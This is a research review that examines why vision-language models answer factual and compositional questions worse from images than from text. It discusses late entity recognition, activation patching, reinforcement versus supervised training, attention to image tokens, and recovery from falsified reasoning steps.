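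Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the photograph. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten of them, with and without an instruction to write out reasoning first.

| VLM | Name, direct answer | Photograph, direct answer | Name, written reasoning | Photograph, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
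| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |

The last three models in the table showed no loss, so the problem is not inherent in VLMs. The loss varied a lot among the other 11 models. The LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only two, which could be chance.

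Written reasoning removed most or all of the gap for Pixtral and GPT-4o, and about half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. This suggests that these models stored the facts but could not always retrieve them from a photograph in one pass. Written reasoning did not help the two smaller LLaVA models in the table catch up. Their developers had changed the language model's weights while training it on images, which may have damaged some of the stored facts. Giving each VLM the name in words would have shown how much of the loss came from any such damage. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored eight points higher from the photograph than its language model did from the name, which suggests that the two versions differ in more than the number of steps.

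### Recognising the glacier too late

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss to where a language model retrieves facts. When it processes the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", feed-forward blocks in the early layers add facts about the glacier to the running state at those words. Later layers carry the relevant fact to the last position, where the model produces its answer. If a VLM recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, the early blocks have already run and cannot add those facts. The small text-only transformers that could not look up Carol's birthplace in their upper layers had much the same problem.

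To check this, the researchers added noise to the name or the image and estimated which layers mattered most for the answer. In the language models, the early layers mattered at the name and the middle-to-late layers mattered at the last position. In the three LLaVA models they examined, only the middle-to-late layers at the last position mattered. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both sets of layers mattered, as in the language models.

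They also trained a linear probe on each layer's states at the words of the question to identify which of 50 kinds of object the picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. GPT-4.1 had the object's identity when it wrote each question, so the wording may have helped the probes. But all five models received such questions, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain why the LLaVA models differed.

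### How much patching recovers

To test causation, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its original language model got right. They copied the output of the language model's early feed-forward blocks at the name into the early layers of the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, while copying it to a random position corrected 16%.

The control considerably weakens the claim, because nearly half of the effect did not depend on choosing the right position, and choosing it well added 19 points. That figure is probably somewhat of an overestimate, because the researchers chose the position by estimating where the patch would push the VLM most strongly towards the language model's answer, and they reported the best range of layers. Both versions inserted information about the right glacier, so the control tests only the effect of position.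 Inserting information about a different glacier would have shown whether the content mattered.

Even a perfect result would not show that late recognition was the cause, because the copied output may already contain "Argentina". The patch would then supply the result of the second step instead of helping the model take it. Back-patching tests the timing more directly. It copies the VLM's own later states into earlier layers, which should let those layers try again to retrieve the fact. This corrected only 13%, slightly less than the random patches. It may have failed because early layers can't use states from later ones. Also, for LLaVA-1.5-13B, the states were copied into layers 13–23, which are not very early. The experiments are good evidence that LLaVA models lack information that language models retrieve early, but only moderate evidence that late recognition is the reason.

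### Wrong entities in newer models

Venhoff and colleagues excluded questions on which the VLM failed to recognise what was in the photograph. This failure is the most common error in newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on 1,257 questions about pictured people, places and things. In 76% of the wrong answers, the reasoning had identified the wrong entity. When the researchers replaced the image with the correct entity's name, the models answered 85% of those questions correctly. So naming the entity would fix roughly 65% of all errors.

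Some of the wrong identifications look like shortcuts. One model inferred a university in the American Midwest from a brick campus with a domed stadium, and answered Northern Iowa. The right answer was Syracuse, which another attempt found by recognising the stadium as the Carrier Dome. The researchers inserted clues of this kind into reasoning that had gone wrong, just before the model proposed its first candidate. This raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while inserting a general description of the image raised it by 2.1 points. The comparison favours the clues because the researchers kept only those that let another model name the entity without seeing the image. It still shows that the four models could often use a distinguishing detail once it was in the text.

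### Two skills trained apart

In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a VLM can combine two skills after training on each one separately. One skill was calculating the areas of shapes from their labelled dimensions, and the other was finding the shape closest to a given one on a grid. The combined question asked for the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour. Each question had two versions, one with a picture and one with a description in words.

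The researchers compared supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's percentage accuracy on the combined question. The models in each column learned the two skills in the same format as the test.

| Training on the separate skills | Words | Pictures |
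|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 13.0 |
| Supervised | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement | 81.2 | 31.2 |

Supervised training made the model almost perfect at each skill in text but nearly eliminated its ability to combine them. The worked solutions followed a fixed pattern for each skill, so the model may have learned to write out one of these patterns regardless of the question. A further test supports this explanation. When the question about a picture asked for the largest area instead of the total, the supervised model scored 1.4% and the reinforcement-trained one scored 95%. A model that kept adding up the areas would score close to zero, so if the supervised model's wrong answers were the totals, it was clearly using a shortcut.

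Reinforcement learning worked well when the problems were in text, so the model could chain the skills, but it worked much less well with pictures. After training on pictures, the model got 74.6% of the area questions and 83.2% of the position questions right. If each combined question needed each skill once and the errors were independent, the model should have got about 62% of them right, twice its actual score. The combined pictures could be larger and more complex, which may account for some of the difference.

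The researchers also had the model describe the picture before reasoning, and they tried rewarding correct intermediate results as well as the final answer. The description alone slightly lowered accuracy on the combined question, to 28.0%. Rewarding intermediate results alone raised it to 39.6%, and doing both raised it to 52.8%. Describing the picture therefore helped only when training also rewarded the steps that used the description.

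### What reinforcement learning changes inside

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning on four tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The model's success rate on the lake task rose from 16% to 78%. Its scores on questions about still images of these tasks, such as how many holes there are, also rose by up to about 11 points. Supervised training on expert solutions brought no such gain.

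To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers trained probes throughout the training. On the lake images, probes on the image encoder's output identified the number of holes 66–69% of the time, with no upward trend. The accuracy of probes in the middle of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. Before the training, the model itself had answered only 29% of these questions correctly. It may have had much of the information without using it, but the probes were small two-layer networks and could have done some of the counting themselves.

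The trained model also paid slightly more attention to the image. An average image token received 34% as much attention as the average token before training and 36% afterwards. To test whether such a change matters, the team added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later layers of the untrained model:

weights = softmax(q · k / √d + λm)

where q and k are the query and key vectors, d is their length, and m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for words. With a suitable λ, accuracy on the hole questions rose from 28.9% to 33.9%. It rose by one to three points on the other three tasks. The percentages fit a test set of 180 lake images, so the largest gain amounts to nine questions. Favouring the words instead lowered accuracy to 23.3%, which makes it less likely that the gain was chance.

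This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. Attention seems to account for part of a modest improvement in answering questions, but success on the lake rose by over 60 points. Most of that rise must come from something else, such as better planning or learned patterns of movement, and the experiments do not separate these causes.

### Six ways to spread the facts

If the difficulty lies in combining different kinds of input, moving some of the facts from text to a picture should make a simple problem harder. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts such as "Erin is friendly", presented as text, speech or a simple diagram. The rules, such as "friendly people are clean", were always in text. Four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters chose among four answers. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, and the last column is for cases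 where all the facts the model received were in text.

| How the facts are spread | Three formats | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in every format | 90.7 | 96.4 |
| A different fact in each, any one of which is enough | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| A chain of facts that ends in text | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| One useful fact, with irrelevant facts in the other formats | 70.3 | 94.5 |
| Three facts, all of them needed | 52.0 | 94.6 |
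| Facts that lead to conflicting answers | no right answer | no right answer |

When the facts conflicted, one model favoured the diagram, one the speech and two the text.

The result for three necessary facts is the most informative. The models scored 73% when all three were in diagrams, 82% when all three were in speech, and 52% when the formats were mixed. If they made independent errors on each fact, they should score about 83% on the mixture, so unfamiliar formats alone can't explain the low score. However, the models differed widely. Phi-4 scored 80% on diagrams alone and 79% on the mixture, while Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 88% to 50%.

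The last fact in the chain was enough to answer the question, and the text-only version contained just that fact. A model could therefore answer without following the chain, and may have done worse on chains because the earlier facts distracted it. Wang and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that the models struggle to reason in several steps across formats.

When asked only to identify the facts in each format, the models did so almost perfectly. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers had them list the facts first and reason in a second step. Spreading attention more evenly in the first four layers also helped, but doing so in later layers had little effect. The researchers conclude that the models fail at integrating the facts rather than perceiving them. That conclusion fits simple diagrams, but a photograph of a glacier is much harder to recognise than a diagram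 that contains the words "Erin" and "friendly".

### Failures with text alone

Integration can also fail when all the facts are in the same format. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026), models had to choose three of eight items that fitted a budget, a weight limit and several other conditions. Gemma-3-27B could read each item correctly on its own, but only 20% of its selections met all the conditions when it worked from pictures, and only 34% when it had the same facts in text. Two thirds of the answers were wrong even without images, so a barrier between images and language can't be the main cause.

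This task is much harder than recalling the glacier's country. There are 56 ways to choose three items from eight, so a model has to search as well as combine facts. The models are also older than most of those Min and colleagues tested. The result shows that reading all the facts is not enough, but it doesn't show that the models can't take two steps in a row.

*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested a simpler combination. Four models averaged 87–91% on separate questions about colours, quantities, positions and partly hidden shapes. They then had to say which side of a picture contained more red circles when some shapes were partly hidden. Without written reasoning, they were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this drop would occur even if they combined the judgments perfectly, because they identified a single partly hidden shape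 only 78% of the time and these pictures contained several.

Written reasoning raised the average to 75.5%. The researchers also made pairs of pictures that differed only in the detail that determined the answer. The models got both pictures right in 21% of pairs without written reasoning and 62% with it. A model that ignored the image would tend to give the same answer for both pictures and get one wrong, so the models must have used the image in their reasoning, at least in this task.

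### When the written step is false

Models can mention visual details in their reasoning without drawing on the image, as their confident descriptions of missing images show. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested how models use an image when it conflicts with their own written reasoning. They began the reasoning of ten open models with a false sentence, such as one calling a black cap red, and let each model continue. The image stayed available throughout, and the researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence.

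On everyday photographs, the models still gave the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 94% when the inserted sentence was neutral. Gemma-4-26B was right 84% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL only 16%. When a written description replaced the photograph, the average rose to 86%. The description stated the fact directly, so the models could find the contradiction by comparing two sentences, whereas with the photograph they had to look at the cap again.

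This experiment resembles activation patching, but it changes a written step instead of an internal one. For the cap, the false sentence contains the wrong answer, so the model may just repeat it. The charts are more informative, because most of those questions required several steps and the false sentence changed only one of the values. In 20% of the chart questions, the models gave the answer that followed from the false value. When those questions needed a calculation, the models had apparently carried the false value through it. Written steps can therefore determine the answer, as expected if the model is chaining them, but this also means an early mistake can override what the image shows.

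*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) replaced the image partway through the reasoning and had the model process the new one from scratch. The more reasoning the model had already written, the worse it was at re-examining the image, and models trained to reason at length declined most sharply.

Models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the image. Their attention to it was at least 74% of the level in cases where the model recovered, and most comparisons showed no clear difference. Doubling the attention to the image changed the recovery rate by less than five points in either direction. Training on examples that corrected a false statement raised InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate across photographs, charts and mathematics from 61% to 88%, while training on the same questions with true statements raised it to 70%. So the model could learn to check the image, but its original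 training had not made it do so reliably.

### A missing step, a bottleneck or a shortcut?

The models that combined area and position in text with 81% accuracy can clearly chain steps, at least when they write them out. Gemma-3 and the larger Qwen2.5-VL also perform two-step recall from photographs about as well as recall from names. The selection task shows a limit on how many conditions a model can handle together, but not a general inability to use one result in the next step.

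Many of the errors disappear when the model is given the entity's name or lists the facts first, which better fits a bottleneck between the image and the rest of the computation. The bottleneck seems to have more than one cause. LLaVA models can name the glacier but don't reliably retrieve facts about it in the same pass, while the newer reasoning models more often misidentify the entity.

Few of these experiments can rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut and the two steps usually lead to the same answer. The closest exception is the supervised model that failed when the question changed from the total area to the largest. For the glacier question, researchers could show a model photographs of similar-looking glaciers in Argentina and Chile, with no flags or signs, and ask for both the name and the country. A model that takes both steps should give the country of the glacier it named, even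 when that name is wrong. A model that relies on the landscape would often name a Chilean glacier and still answer "Argentina".
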